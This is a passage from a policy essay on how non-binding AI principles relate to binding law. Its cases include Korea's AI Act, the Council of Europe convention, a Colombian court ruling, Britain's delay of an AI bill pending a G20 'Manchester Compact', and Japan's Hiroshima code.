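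It is hard to say how much the four instruments influenced the Act. South Korea adheres to the OECD Recommendation and co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its parliament passed the Act only seven months later. But Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years by then. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations cannot come from the Seoul commitments, which contain no such number. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the same figure. The four texts probably made the general idea of oversight familiar in South Korea, as they did elsewhere, while the operative details came from other governments' rules.

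### A treaty and a court

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the binding alternative to the four instruments. Its drafters took the definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 revision, as they acknowledged in their explanatory report. The convention is therefore another clear case of a non-binding definition becoming binding.

States that join the convention must adopt measures to ensure adequate oversight, tailored to the context and the risks. This is a legal duty, but it is hardly more precise than the OECD's reference to what is appropriate to the context. For private companies, a state may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other means, so two parties could treat the same hiring software differently. No international court rules on compliance. The parties meet in a conference and report to it on what they have done, much as governments do at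 UNESCO.

The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force once five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, have ratified it. The EU's ratification in May 2026 does not count towards those three, because the EU is not a member. In September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed. Britain signed on the first day but had not ratified it by mid-November 2026. Governments that present new principles as a first step towards binding rules already have a treaty they could ratify.

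Courts could also give an instrument binding force by using it to interpret a constitution. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined how a judge had used ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical care. It held that such tools cannot replace a judge's own reasoning, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance. The ruling is consistent with paragraph 63 of UNESCO's Recommendation, which calls for human oversight when courts use AI. But the right to due process is enough to support the ruling, so the court could have reached it without the Recommendation.

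### Britain waits for principles

Critics of soft law worry that it delays binding law. A government under pressure to act can announce principles, cite them when someone asks for a bill, and wait. This claim can be tested by reversing the test for restraint. Someone must have proposed a binding rule, a decision-maker must have cited a non-binding instrument as a reason to wait, the rule must then have stalled, and nothing else should explain the delay better.

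Britain comes close to being a case of delay. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described British law on AI as patchy and confused and urged the government to legislate. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham indicated to a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

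Burnham was referring to the principles of the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree at its summit in November 2027. Under the compact, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check their work, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and companies would keep powerful models away from people who want to misuse them. On human control, Burnham told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned him, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

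The compact cannot have caused the whole delay, because the bill was already late. In a House of Lords debate a year before Burnham spoke, a minister could not confirm the timing of a bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In July 2026, the government answered a similar question by pointing to a different bill, intended to make regulation support growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The wish for investment explains the early delay better than any international text does, though the compact provides a more respectable reason to keep delaying.

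Waiting for the summit could add a long delay, because it would leave the government about 21 months to pass a bill before the next general election is due in August 2029. That is enough time in principle, since the Data (Use and Access) Act took eight months, but an AI bill would probably need a consultation first, and the summit may not produce an agreement. A Conservative data bill failed because the 2024 election came before it could pass.

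Waiting also gives other governments influence over British law. The G20 works by consensus, so if a British bill depends on a G20 agreement, a government that dislikes regulation can delay the bill by holding up the agreement. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called super intelligence. Trump may since have softened, because Burnham attributed the word "guardrails" to him when presenting the compact.

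It is also not obvious that governments still need to agree on a principle of human control. Britain has already endorsed human oversight in the OECD and UNESCO texts and in the Seoul ministerial statement. By 22 September 2026, however, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). Burnham told the UN that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker", which might explain why it did not sign a text that others had written.

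The compact and the bill also address different problems. Burnham is mainly worried about AI systems that build their own successors with little human involvement. The human rights committee was concerned with software that flags workers for disciplinary action or profiles prisoners, and with people who do not know that AI played a part in a decision about them. An agreement on frontier models would not settle how quickly a benefits agency must offer a claimant a human review, so there is little reason for rules on such decisions to wait for it.

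Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. Britain's AI Security Institute had just warned him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was very uncertain about this. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If Parliament passed a law on self-improving AI before such standards existed, the law might require the wrong tests.

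### Did Hiroshima delay a Japanese law?

Japan started the Hiroshima process and has provided many of its reports. At home it relies mainly on voluntary guidance for companies, and its 2025 AI law does not penalize developers that ignore it. A critic could conclude that the Hiroshima code took the place of stricter legislation.

Japan, however, already preferred voluntary rules before the G7 issued the Hiroshima code in 2023. In 2021, an expert group at its economy ministry had concluded that binding rules for AI in general were unnecessary for the time being. The code is therefore at least partly a product of that preference. This is the same common-cause problem as with the Seoul commitments and California's law. A government that wants few binding rules will both promote voluntary codes and pass light laws, so the two will appear together even if neither affects the other.

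The code may still make it easier to defend a preference for guidance over binding rules. A Japanese minister can cite the companies' published reports as evidence that guidance works. The OECD does not verify those reports, but anyone who wants a binding duty of oversight has to explain why the reports are not enough.

Elsewhere, voluntary instruments have not prevented legislation. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks after the G7 welcomed the Hiroshima code, and California passed SB 53 sixteen months after the Seoul summit. These legislatures already wanted to act. If voluntary instruments delay laws anywhere, they probably do so where the government is already reluctant to legislate and needs something to show its critics.

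### Do agreed principles make later laws compatible?

Defenders of starting with principles argue that the delay is worth it. If countries first agree on what they mean by human control or a serious incident, their laws will be compatible, and a company can design one set of controls for all of them. Burnham made this argument when he said agreed guardrails would have everyone "talking the same language". The argument is serious, particularly for human oversight, because a common rule gives companies less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

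Some evidence suggests that voluntary and binding rules can be made compatible. In June 2026 the French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared the new Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions cover subjects also covered by the EU rules, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly. A company can therefore reuse much of its European paperwork, although only about 46% of all the questions align strongly or partly.

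The EU had adopted the binding AI Act and the code before the OECD launched the new questionnaire. Companies are now filling in the voluntary form with evidence they prepared to meet a legal duty. Being able to reuse evidence this way is useful, but it is not a reason to postpone a law.

The OECD's definition of an AI system is a better example for the defenders. The EU and the Council of Europe both used it, and Colorado's legislators used nearly the same words in 2024, so a company selling in all these places faces similar questions about what counts as AI. But the EU did not pause work on its law to wait for the definition. Its negotiators adjusted their text while the OECD was revising its own, and the two bodies seem to have learned from each other.

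Britain could likewise publish a draft bill in 2027 while it negotiates the compact, and leave the technical tests to regulations that ministers can update when the standards are ready. Other G20 governments would then have a concrete text to discuss, including rules on who must be able to stop an AI system and how quickly.
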